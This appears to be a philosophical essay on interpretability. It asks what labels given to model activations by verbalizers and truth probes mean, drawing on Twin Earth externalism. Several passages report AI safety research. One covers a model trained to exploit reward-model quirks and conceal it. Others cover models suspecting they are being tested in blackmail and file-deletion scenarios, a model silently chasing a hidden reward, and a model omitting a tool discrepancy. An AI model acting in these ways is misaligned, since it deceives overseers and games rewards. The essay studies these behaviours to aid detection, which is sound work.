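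Even the protection against mislabeling the liquid depends on pairing each model with its own verbalizer. Suppose somebody swaps the twin models' verbalizers. The verbalizers have the same weights, so they still write the same words. But if history fixes content, Twin Earth's verbalizer now mislabels an activation that represents H₂O, because it writes "water" and means XYZ.

A model that reports on its own activations would be closer to Burge's thinker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Lindsey in which models could sometimes report a direction that researchers had added to their activations. But such a report can also be wrong, since making it doesn't put the direction there. Even for people, Burge's account applies only to thoughts they are having at the moment, not to standing beliefs and desires, and Boghossian pointed out that it doesn't apply to fear. Judging that you are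 afraid doesn't make you afraid, and the same seems true of desperation.

### Slow switching

Boghossian also doubts that Burge's self-verifying judgments amount to knowledge. But he grants that knowing something doesn't require ruling out every alternative. Someone can know by looking that he is holding a dime even if he can't tell it from every imaginable counterfeit. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* applies the same reasoning to Twin Earth, since people who have no contact with such a planet don't need to rule out that they are having its inhabitants' thoughts.

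Boghossian therefore describes a man who does have contact with it. Without the man's knowledge, someone moves him back and forth between the two planets. Each time he stays long enough for the local concepts to replace his old ones. Soon after one return to Earth, he is asked whether he has recently had thoughts involving a concept that is like arthritis but different. He says no, and he is wrong. The argument from memory then runs:

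1. If he has forgotten nothing, he still knows whatever he knew last month.
2. He has forgotten nothing.
3. He doesn't know now whether his thoughts last month were about arthritis or tharthritis.
4. So he didn't know last month either.

An externalist can reject the first premise. The man has lost the concept he was using last month, and losing a concept may be a way to lose knowledge without forgetting anything in the usual sense. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, argues that both Boghossian's argument and the replies to it overlook what scientists have learned about memory. Another complaint doesn't depend on memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes the worry that such self-knowledge is "hollow" because it doesn't help people avoid simple logical errors.

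A verbalizer's records could be uninformative in a similar way. Suppose a model and its verbalizer spend ten years at the reservoir on Twin Earth, and what they represent gradually changes from H₂O to XYZ as a result. The verbalizer writes "water" in every entry. Each entry may have been right when the verbalizer wrote it, but an auditor who read them all in order would not notice the change.

If only training fixes content, a switch in content requires new training. Developers retrain their models, but a verbalizer copied from the old version doesn't change when they do. After an update on Twin Earth's text, the model's activation might be partly about XYZ while the old verbalizer's word "water" still referred only to H₂O. The developers could restore the shared history by making a new verbalizer from the updated model.

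## What tests on a model can and cannot show about its content

A verbalizer that means the wrong planet's liquid by "water" is an unusual sort of mistake. It is more ordinary for a "water" probe to respond to any clear liquid, and a few sentences about gin would expose that. Researchers check a label by comparing it with its rivals, meaning other labels that might fit the same internal state. What a test can show depends on where the rivals disagree:

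- Visible rivals disagree about data that researchers already have. If a water probe responds to training sentences about kettles, then "the sea" is a visible rival to "water", and anyone who reads the sentences can rule it out.
- Hidden rivals agree on all the data so far but disagree about some input or intervention that nobody has tried. "Clear liquid" is a hidden rival to "water" if none of the sentences mentions gin.
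- Twin contents, such as water and XYZ, agree on every input and every intervention, because models with the same weights respond identically to all of them.

Most real mislabelling seems to involve hidden rivals. Visible rivals are easy to rule out, and twin contents require two communities that write exactly the same text about different things, but there are many hidden rivals. If a researcher has tried a probe on 2,000 sentences and the probe could only ever be given 20 more, there are 2²⁰ ways (about a million) to sort those 20 into yes and no, and each gives a property that fits everything she has seen. Most of these properties are too contrived to worry about, but one natural rival is enough to make her label wrong. For example, the label "green" fitted two of Anthropic's features equally well until somebody suppressed the features.

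### Probes for truth

A direction that separates true statements from false ones might really separate statements people commonly believe from those they don't, or statements a labeller would approve from those she would reject.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They used pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives the statement a probability p and the negation a probability q, training reduces

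(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

averaged over many pairs. The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The minimum keeps the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything, since the loss is 0.25 when p and q are both 0.5 but only 0.0025 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, though. The loss is just as low for any property that exactly one statement in each pair has. Being widely believed comes close, since people who have heard of Paris believe either that it is in France or that it isn't.

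In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead trained classifiers, or probes, on a language model's activations for statements labelled true or false, and the probes learned to separate the two. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that these probes failed to generalize to negated versions of the statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that this failure had more to do with the language model than with the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, counting any score better than chance as a success. According to the summary by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probes generalized well to simple logical variations and less well to exam and trivia questions.

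Poulis and colleagues found that the result also depends on which layer the probe reads. They trained probes at every layer of four small models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Each of their simplest probes learned from 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." With so many dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 1,116 activations, even if they are labeled at random. A probe therefore has to be judged on new statements. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

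From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. Probes that had picked up only noise would have scored about 0.5, so these probes were detecting something that reliably goes with falsehood when a statement contains "not". They were probably detecting whether the city and the country belong together.

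| Statement | True? | Do the city and country match? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | No |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | Yes | By many people |

An affirmative statement about a city's location is true exactly when the city and country it names match, so no number of new statements of that kind could have separated truth from matching. Negated statements separate the two completely, because they are true exactly when the city and country don't match.

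The probes improved in deeper layers. At layer 7, a direction that flips with negation accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation in the activations, and a direction that ignores negation accounted for about 10 percent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 percent, and by the middle layers the direction that ignores negation dominated. Two researchers could therefore both label a direction "truth", one using layer 7 and the other a later layer, but only the direction from the later layer would pass the test with "not".

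The later directions did not always generalize either. Some of the statements required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but along a different direction from the one that worked for the shorter ones. Putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement also changed the direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. The models may represent truth in several ways, or each probe may have found the result of one kind of check. Either way, "truth" is too broad a label for any one of these directions.

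Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found something similar in 16 openly available models. Common probing methods gave no reliable direction that transferred to new settings, and sometimes did worse than asking the model directly. They also found that truth and falsehood are not represented symmetrically in the activations, and that models have a separate signal for statements that are neither. A probe with only two labels must give one of them to such statements, so a low score labelled "false" may mean only that the model does not represent the statement as true. Testing the probe on a statement about an invented town could distinguish the two readings.

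Negation and counting do not separate truth from common belief, or from what a labeller would say, because almost everyone is right about Paris. Doing so requires statements that people commonly get wrong, such as the one about Sydney. But a high score for that statement could mean either that the probe tracks common belief, or that it tracks what the model takes to be true and the model picked up the mistake from its training text.

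### When an internal state is mistaken

Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem, and Joan's taking a fox for a cat was an example. In a standard version, a horse detector is active when a cow stands in a field at night. The detector may have mistaken the cow for a horse, or it may be a detector of horses and of cows at night and have made no mistake. Correlation alone favours the second interpretation, because under it the detector is never wrong.

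When a feature responds to an odd mixture of things, interpretability researchers may conclude that it has several meanings when it has one that the model sometimes misapplies. Suppose a feature activates on descriptions of horses and also on descriptions of cows in the dark. It could mean "horse", with the cows as errors, or it could mean "horse or cow in the dark". Showing the model more cows in the dark won't help, because both labels can account for the result. A researcher has to look at what the model does next. If the feature leads the model to write about saddles and foals, the model is treating the cow as a horse. If the feature stops activating when the next sentence mentions mooing, the model seems to have corrected an error. If the model wrote only about a large animal in the dark, that would be better evidence for the mixed label.

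In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property of its input. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Probes test for information and interventions test for use. To test for possible error, a researcher can change the activation so that it carries the wrong value, then check whether the model proceeds as if that value were correct. The Othello network passes all three tests, since it made moves suited to a white tile when the tile on the board was black. The truth probes of Poulis and colleagues pass only the test for information, because the study didn't examine whether the models' outputs depend on the probes' directions.

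Harding's criteria also help with the statement about Sydney. A researcher can ask the model for the capital of Australia in several ways. If it reliably answers "Canberra" but the probe still scores the statement about Sydney as true, the score more likely reflects a common belief than a mistake by the model itself. If changing the activation along the probe's direction also changes whether the model agrees with a statement, that is evidence that the model uses the information the probe detects.

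These methods can distinguish many hidden rival interpretations of an internal state, but only given an assumption about which responses count as mistakes. A teleosemanticist would look to training for the basis of that assumption, and ask whether the detector persisted through training because it picked out horses. None of these methods can distinguish twin contents, which differ only because of differences in the environment.

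### Labels nobody had thought of

Researchers can use probes to compare only the labels people have already thought of. A verbalizer's text can suggest new ones, and an auditing game provides the best evidence that these suggestions are useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had given a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about a nonexistent Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study listed 52 quirks that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this.

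An auditor, itself an AI model, won the game if it discovered that the model had learned about these flaws in reward models and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that auditors with a verbalizer won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without one won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. "Likes chocolate in recipes" and "adds chocolate because reward models favour it" are hidden rivals that fit the same recipes. Features from a sparse autoencoder pointed the auditor to individual quirks such as the chocolate, while the verbalizer's text sometimes connected those quirks to reward models.

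The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights held whatever that model had learned about the Oxford study. It could have recognised a recipe from the activation and supplied the rest from memory. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that this worry is realistic. They tested two earlier kinds of verbalizer on questions such as which currency a country uses. A model given the text but no activations matched the better verbalizer for Llama 3, where both were right 64 percent of the time, and beat it for Ministral, by 68 percent to 61.

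They then gave the two models different knowledge. When they trained a target model on biographies of people with invented names, foods and sports, verbalizers that had not seen the biographies got every question wrong. This might mean only that the activations did not contain the answers in readable form. The reverse experiment is less open to that objection, because the verbalizer had learned the biographies and the target had not, so the activations could not have supplied the answers. One verbalizer still named the right favourite food 45 percent of the time, with at most ten foods to choose from.

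Li and colleagues used models with 8 billion weights and did not test natural language autoencoders. There is also evidence on the other side. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers to answer questions about activations. The verbalizers could recover facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a model, even though the input text mentioned none of them and the verbalizers had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released versions often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and invented details when pressed for more. Many of their successes could have come from working out the nearby text and paraphrasing it.

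In the auditing game, verbalizers trained at a later layer named specific quirks but never mentioned reward models. They also began as copies of the audited model, so memory alone can't explain the difference, which suggests that the activations did contribute something. A stronger control would start the verbalizer from a copy of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had never been trained on text about the Oxford study. An auditor who only wants to discover what the model has learned may not care whether the secret comes from the activation or the copy, but the source matters a great deal to anyone who wants to label the activation.

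### Picking out an activation without describing it

Slava Chalnev developed a method similar to natural language autoencoders at about the same time. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, he tested whether its descriptions were specific enough to identify the activations they came from. He generated descriptions of 1,000 activations from a small model, turned each description back into an activation and looked for the closest match. The right activation was the closest match 95.7 percent of the time and among the closest five 99.1 percent.

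Chalnev warns that this mostly confirms that the round trip works, not that the descriptions are good. For a story problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions also omitted information that the activations contained. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe read the first digit from the activations every time, but only 52 percent of the descriptions included it.

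Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstructing an activation from a verbalizer's description cannot guarantee that the description is true. In their example, a verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right activation. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news would not change the reconstruction score. A false claim would not lower the score either, as long as its wording led the reconstructor to the same activation.

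In the rabbit couplet example, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text changed the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld reply that this result doesn't answer the argument, because the evidence came from what the model wrote after the change, not from the reconstruction score. That seems right, and it suggests that researchers should treat a verbalizer's description of what an activation does as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it.

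Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the input text worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The result also concerned only what the text was about, not what the model was doing with it. They trust broad themes more than details. They also place more trust in claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more often true.

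In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested a released verbalizer for a 7-billion-weight model by reversing its claims one at a time. The verbalizer scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but reversing a claim noticeably changed the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. The true figure is probably higher, because a related test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28 percent of the time.

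In small artificial settings, where the correct description was known exactly, Dingeto also found private codes. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer wrote false words that its own reconstructor had learned to rely on, much as if "sand" and "water" had been swapped. Dingeto exposed the codes by substituting a separately trained reconstructor, which relied on the false words far less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own verbalizers, since paraphrasing the text or translating it into French barely lowered the score. But a consistent swap of "sand" and "water" could survive a paraphrase, so a separate reconstructor is a better test for that fault.

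Reconstruction can rule out a label that leads to the wrong activation, but it can't choose between rival labels that lead to the right one or distinguish twin contents.

### Testing the label "this is a test"

In a version of the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone. It never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the verbalizer's text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In another test, the model had opportunities to delete important files. The model never wrote that it suspected anything, but Anthropic found signs of suspicion in 16 percent of cases. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

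Nobody can observe what the model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion:

- They compared tests with real use.
- They added and subtracted a direction obtained by telling the model that it was being tested.
- They had Claude rewrite test questions to read like ordinary requests. A chemistry question in exam style became a message from someone who had just run the experiment.

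How often the verbalizer's text mentioned a test generally changed as expected. The rate rose and fell with the added direction, and on the rewritten questions it fell or stayed the same in all eleven cases.

This rules out the possibility that the verbalizer mentions tests at random. Šekrst and Geld object that it doesn't rule out other interpretations, such as "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is in the format of a benchmark". A state with either of these contents would mostly respond to the same changes. For instance, making a question more realistic removes the exam format along with the reason for suspicion.

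Inputs that separate these labels are easy to find. For example, a student who pastes in homework gives the model an exam question without testing the model. If the verbalizer mentioned an evaluation just as often for homework as for a benchmark with the same wording, "exam format" would look like the better label. But the model might instead have mistaken the homework for a test, as the detector might have mistaken the cow for a horse. So a researcher would also have to check whether the state affects behaviour as suspicion of a test should, perhaps by making the model more careful when it could do harm.

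Some existing results suggest rival interpretations. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work at Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In these, the words "evaluation" and "test" described the topic, not the model's own situation.

A verbalizer's failure to mention something is also only weak evidence that the model isn't representing it. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each response, and in the blackmail test this method detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing.

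### Evidence from outside the model

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the verbalizer's text suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, and they later found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the reply in its original language.

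The discovery is good evidence because the verbalizer could not have influenced it. Predicting the reply in those examples meant guessing the language the question was first written in, so training would have favored a state that tracked the user's supposed native language over one that merely responded to Russian topics. Training data can also reveal rival interpretations of a feature before anyone tests for them. A developer who learns that every passage about water in a collection came from ships' logs knows to test her "water" feature on passages about kettles and ponds.

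Records of how people rated answers can similarly help in choosing inputs to test for truth. If the raters checked each answer against a product manual, the inputs to try are questions about the points the manual gets wrong.

Only evidence from outside the model can distinguish twin contents. A developer could use a record of where each document came from to establish that people on Earth wrote her model's training text, and she could use chemistry to find out what those people drank. On the inheritance view, that would be enough to choose "water" over "twin water", but on a theory that ties content to present surroundings, she would also need a record of where the model has been used.

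## Which safety claims depend on wide content

No experiment on a model could show its developer that people on Earth wrote its training text. Whether she needs to know this depends on what she wants to claim about the model. In the 1980s, philosophers of psychology similarly debated whether the difference between Oscar's thoughts and his twin's is useful to a science of the mind.

### Whether a science should treat the twins' thoughts as different

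Fodor thought that it has none. His astronaut example was about comparing what two people can do by putting them in the same place. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he added an example about a coin, which Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, examines in detail. Call every particle in the universe an H-particle while a certain dime of Fodor's lies heads up, and a T-particle while it lies tails up. By turning the coin over, Fodor can change the type of every particle there is. No physicist would adopt this classification, because it makes no difference to what any particle does. Fodor thought it just as pointless to classify thoughts by which liquid fills the thinker's lakes. His argument runs:

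1. Sciences that look for causes classify things by their causal powers.
2. Two things have the same causal powers if they would have the same effects in every situation that the laws of nature allow.
3. The twins' thoughts would have the same effects in the same situations, because the twins' brains are alike.
4. So a scientific psychology should classify the twins' thoughts as the same.

One objection is that the twins behave differently, since Oscar asks for water and his twin asks for another liquid. Fodor replied that this difference would then make their brain states different too, which is absurd. Egan answers him with the example of two telephone answering machines. A company sells identical machines to a single man and to the Isle of View Hotel. Both make the same sounds, but the man's callers hear "I love you" and the hotel's callers hear "Isle of View". A linguist counts two messages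 and an engineer counts one type of machine, and both are right. Egan adds that the example doesn't prove Fodor's opponents right either, because the machines' locations are enough to explain why the messages differ.

Egan challenges Fodor's argument with a distinction Burge had already drawn in "Individualism and Psychology" (1986). Burge accepted that the world can affect a person's mind only through the body, but argued that scientists may still use facts about the surroundings to decide what kind of state a person is in. Egan points out that other sciences do this. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed, and biologists would count an animal exactly like a pterodactyl as a new species if it evolved from different ancestors. Egan thinks the trouble with classifying particles as H-particles is that it explains nothing that ordinary physics doesn't already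 explain, not that it depends on something outside the particle.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor conceded in 1991 that some relations to the surroundings, such as being a planet, affect causal powers. He proposed that, roughly, a relation doesn't count as a cause of anything it is logically connected to. Living among lakes of H₂O helps make Oscar's request a request for water, but partly by definition, so under this proposal it doesn't count as a cause. *Causal powers and conceptual connections* (1992) objects that Fodor interprets this condition inconsistently, and that no consistent interpretation supports his conclusion. In *Relational Properties, Causal Powers and Psychological Laws*, Crawford (2003) agrees with Fodor that the twins belong to the same psychological kind, but rejects his reason. Crawford argues that the particular relations in Putnam's and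 Burge's stories make no difference to causal powers, but that other relations between a thinker and her surroundings do.

Burge also claimed that David Marr's theory of vision, a leading one at the time, already classifies visual states by what normally causes them. Egan doubts that the theory needs to assign contents at all. But one assumption that the theory attributes to the visual system shows what the surroundings contribute. The system treats moving points as parts of a rigid object whenever such an object could produce their motion. Given this assumption, three views of four points that don't lie in a single plane are enough to work out the object's shape. In a world where most objects changed shape as they moved, a creature's visual system could run the same computation just as smoothly, but it would often get the shape wrong.

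### Predicting an output and judging a state

A language model's next output also depends only on its weights and its input, so a developer can predict or steer it using only what the twin models share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the verbalizer's text as they had for the rabbit couplet, changing "rewarded" to "penalized", odd answers became much more common. The edit's effect didn't depend on whether anyone was really handing out rewards.

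The philosopher Brian Loar makes the same point with an example about a person. Somebody finds a diary from either Earth or Twin Earth, with the entry "No swimming today; the water is too rough." A reader can explain why the diarist stayed on shore, and predict that she will swim when it is calmer, without knowing which planet she lives on. Egan finds this largely convincing, and concludes that psychology doesn't have to ignore a person's surroundings but, given its aims, probably will. An auditor who reads a transcript from an unknown model is in the same position as the diary's reader.

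Predictions about what happens outside the model require facts about its surroundings. If twin agents each order twenty bottles of "water" for an office, one office will receive H₂O and the other XYZ. But an internalist can predict both deliveries without attributing different thoughts to the agents, by combining what the agents share with a separate fact about each planet's suppliers.

Developers also want to know whether a model's belief is true, its statement honest or its goal satisfied. Each of these judgments compares a state with something else, so the developer has to know what the state is about. Chalmers proposes that researchers build a "thought log", a running list of a system's beliefs and goals. For a chess program, it might record the goal "I win this game of chess" and a judgment, with 80 percent confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win. Suppose the program is playing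 a hundred opponents and reaches the same position against two of them. The entries for the two games could be identical, even if the program wins one and loses the other. To tell which goal the program achieved, the developer has to know which game each entry belongs to.

### "This is a test"

What the word "this" refers to in "this is a test" also depends on where the model is running, so the same internal state can be correct during a safety test and incorrect during real work.

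Using a verbalizer, Anthropic found signs of an internal state about being tested in 16 percent of runs of the coding test that involves deleting files and 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a rate above 5 percent in ten of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned any suspicion of being tested.

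These percentages are the share of runs in which the verbalizer's text mentions an evaluation for at least one of 50 randomly chosen tokens. They don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. If mentions occurred independently across tokens, a rate of 16 percent would correspond to about one token in 290, and sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate to about 29 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare settings.

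Without a label, a developer could tell from the figures that a certain state is much more common in tests than in real use. With the label "this is a test", she can also say that the state is correct in the coding test and mistaken in the real conversations. The label gives her a possible reason to distrust good behaviour in the test, which she could check by suppressing the state and seeing whether the model behaves worse. It also gives her a reason to look at the mistakes, because a model that takes a customer's server for a practice server might delete files that it would otherwise protect. Even a rate well under 1 percent could mean thousands of mistakes in a million conversations.

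A developer can produce the same state in both settings by copying a real conversation up to the moment when the model is about to act, then letting it continue on a sealed-off copy of the customer's files. The text is the same, so the activations are the same. If the model represents the situation as real, it is right in the original and wrong in the copy. Replays are useful tests because a model that sees only the text can't recognise one until the copy starts to behave differently from the original.

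An internalist will say that the state has the same content in both settings, roughly "the situation I am in is a test", which is true in one setting and false in the other. Externalists can agree, as Burge did about the belief that "this apple" is wholesome. Other externalists might say that the state is about a particular test run in one case and a particular customer's server in the other. On either view, the developer can easily look up where the run took place, and she then marks the state as correct or mistaken.

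The word "test" leaves more room for disagreement. If a company releases an early version of its model to a thousand customers, some people would call this a test and others would call it real use. On Burge's account, whether the model is wrong to represent the situation as a test depends on how its community uses the word. An internalist would look at how the model distinguishes tests from other situations. But the customers could lose their files whichever account is right, so the developer has reason to take the same precautions.

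### A probe for lies

To lie is, roughly, to say what you take to be false in order to mislead someone. A statement can be false without being a lie, so a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones isn't yet a lie detector. Suppose a model takes a museum to be open on Mondays, and a visitor asks about its opening hours:

| What the model says | If the museum is open on Mondays | If the museum is closed on Mondays |
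|---|---|---|
| "It's open on Mondays" | Sincere and true | Sincere but mistaken |
| "It's closed on Mondays", in order to mislead | A lie, and false | An attempted lie that happens to be true |

A developer can find out which column applies by ringing the museum, but to identify the row she has to know what the model takes to be true. Chalmers suggests that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer probably has a false belief, while one whose answer changes with the wording may be making different judgments at different times. The developer would respond to a sincere mistake by giving the model better information about museums, and to a lie by investigating why it wanted to mislead the visitor.

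Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which a true answer may still have been dishonest. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. According to the system prompt, the user couldn't see the tool's output and the model was to report results accurately. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its answer was true as a statement about arithmetic but false as a report of what the tool had returned.

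The verbalizer's text mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had detected the discrepancy, not planned to deceive. They checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. The graphs suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and relied on that more than on the tool's result. Whether a probe labeled "lie" should respond here depends on whether the label concerns the sum or the tool's output. Internalists and externalists can settle this in the same way, because the numbers are the same for both twins and the tool's output is in the transcript.

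Words such as "water" bring the disagreement back, but it affects truth much more than honesty. Let B be the content of what a model takes to be true and S the content of what it says. The statement expresses what the model takes to be true when

S = B

Moving from Earth to Twin Earth replaces H₂O with XYZ in the content of both the model's statement and its belief, so the two match on Twin Earth exactly when they match on Earth. If one twin model tells a user that a tank contains no water while believing it is full of water, the other twin does the same about XYZ. The twins therefore lie on the same occasions, and an accurate lie probe could be right about both without anyone knowing which liquid is in the tank.

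This argument assumes that the model's words and its internal states get their contents from the same place. If the words take their reference from the user while the internal states keep the reference they had in training, the two can differ without any intent to deceive. For example, suppose a model receives identical messages from an operator in Texas and another in Yorkshire, and tells both that a tank holds 500 gallons. That is about 1,893 litres in American gallons and 2,273 in British gallons. An externalist who traces content to mostly American training text may say that the model's internal state is about American gallons both times, even though the Yorkshire operator takes the answer to be in British gallons. An internalist may say that both states are about whatever unit people nearby call a gallon.

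Neither would call the model a liar, but the misunderstanding matters if the tank in Yorkshire overflows. The developer can prevent it by having the model give the volume in litres, which doesn't require settling the philosophical question. The model's answer in litres depends only on its weights and the prompt. This fix works because people know about the two kinds of gallon and have written about them, whereas nobody in 1750 could have asked either twin model to specify H₂O or XYZ.

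### A goal whose surroundings change

A developer trains a coding agent to get the user's approval before it deletes files. In all its training text and ratings, the approval came from people. A customer later gets tired of the requests and connects a script that answers "Approved" automatically. The agent keeps asking, gets that answer and deletes the files. Whether the agent is still achieving its goal depends on what the goal is about.

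Finding a feature for approval wouldn't show that the agent wants approval, because the same concept can also figure in a belief. Chalmers thinks that wanting something probably involves acting in ways the system believes will bring it about. This narrows down the agent's goal but leaves at least two candidates, a person's approval and the appearance of the word "Approved", because asking for approval in training led to both.

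Teleosemantics seems well suited to this question because it ties a state's content to what training optimized the state to reflect. On this view, a map is about a city, and not the reverse, because the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the city. Goals are harder to explain this way, because a system with a goal acts to change the world to fit the goal. A thermostat, for example, heats the room until its reading, which tracks the room's temperature, matches its setting. Training therefore needn't have optimized an agent's goal to reflect anything.

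One way around this is to look at the agent's beliefs. The agent presumably uses the same concept of approval in its goal and in its beliefs about whether the user has agreed. If training optimized that concept to track people's agreement, the goal is about people's agreement too. Another way is to ask what training rewarded. If raters preferred the agent's behaviour because it left a person in charge, the goal may be about a person's approval, but if an automatic scorer only checked for the word "Approved", the goal may be about the word. Choosing between these interpretations may require knowing what the developers wanted, and the contents of their goals also need explaining. This regress can end with natural selection, which can shape people's minds without wanting anything.

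Externalists disagree about what the agent's goal is about once the script takes over. If the agent's history determines this, the goal is still about people, and the script is fooling the agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* describes two views on which content can change with a thinker's surroundings. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens hold that a thinker's current environment always determines the contents of her thoughts. Burge thinks that contents change gradually, as a thinker becomes committed to different things. The first view suggests that the agent's goal is now about the script's replies. The answer is less clear on Burge's view, because an agent whose weights never change may not form new commitments.

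Internalists can more easily say what stays the same. Gabriel Segal thinks that all content is narrow and that a concept can survive a change in what it applies to. Chalmers treats narrow content as a pattern across many possible situations, including one in which the agent discovers that a script is answering. The developer can easily create that situation by telling the agent about the script, then see what it does. If it stops deleting files and asks for a person, she can solve the problem by keeping it informed. If it carries on, she needs to retrain it or build in a check that it can't bypass. An externalist would recommend the same experiment, since its result shows which remedy is likely to work.

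The agent's history could still affect how she describes the failure. On a selection theory, an agent trained by raters who cared about human control misses its goal when the script tricks it, while an agent with identical weights that was trained with the automatic scorer fully achieves its goal. That difference might matter in an incident report or a dispute over who was at fault. But the two agents respond identically to every message, and the same further training would change them in the same way, so a customer who wants a person to approve deletions has to make the same repairs to both.

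The developer may also have claimed that the agent deletes files only after a person approves. That claim became false when the customer connected the script, although the agent's weights hadn't changed. If nobody noticed the script, nobody would think to ask the agent about it, and more tests on the agent alone wouldn't reveal the problem. To keep making the claim, the developer has to monitor who or what sends the approvals, whichever account of the agent's goal is right.
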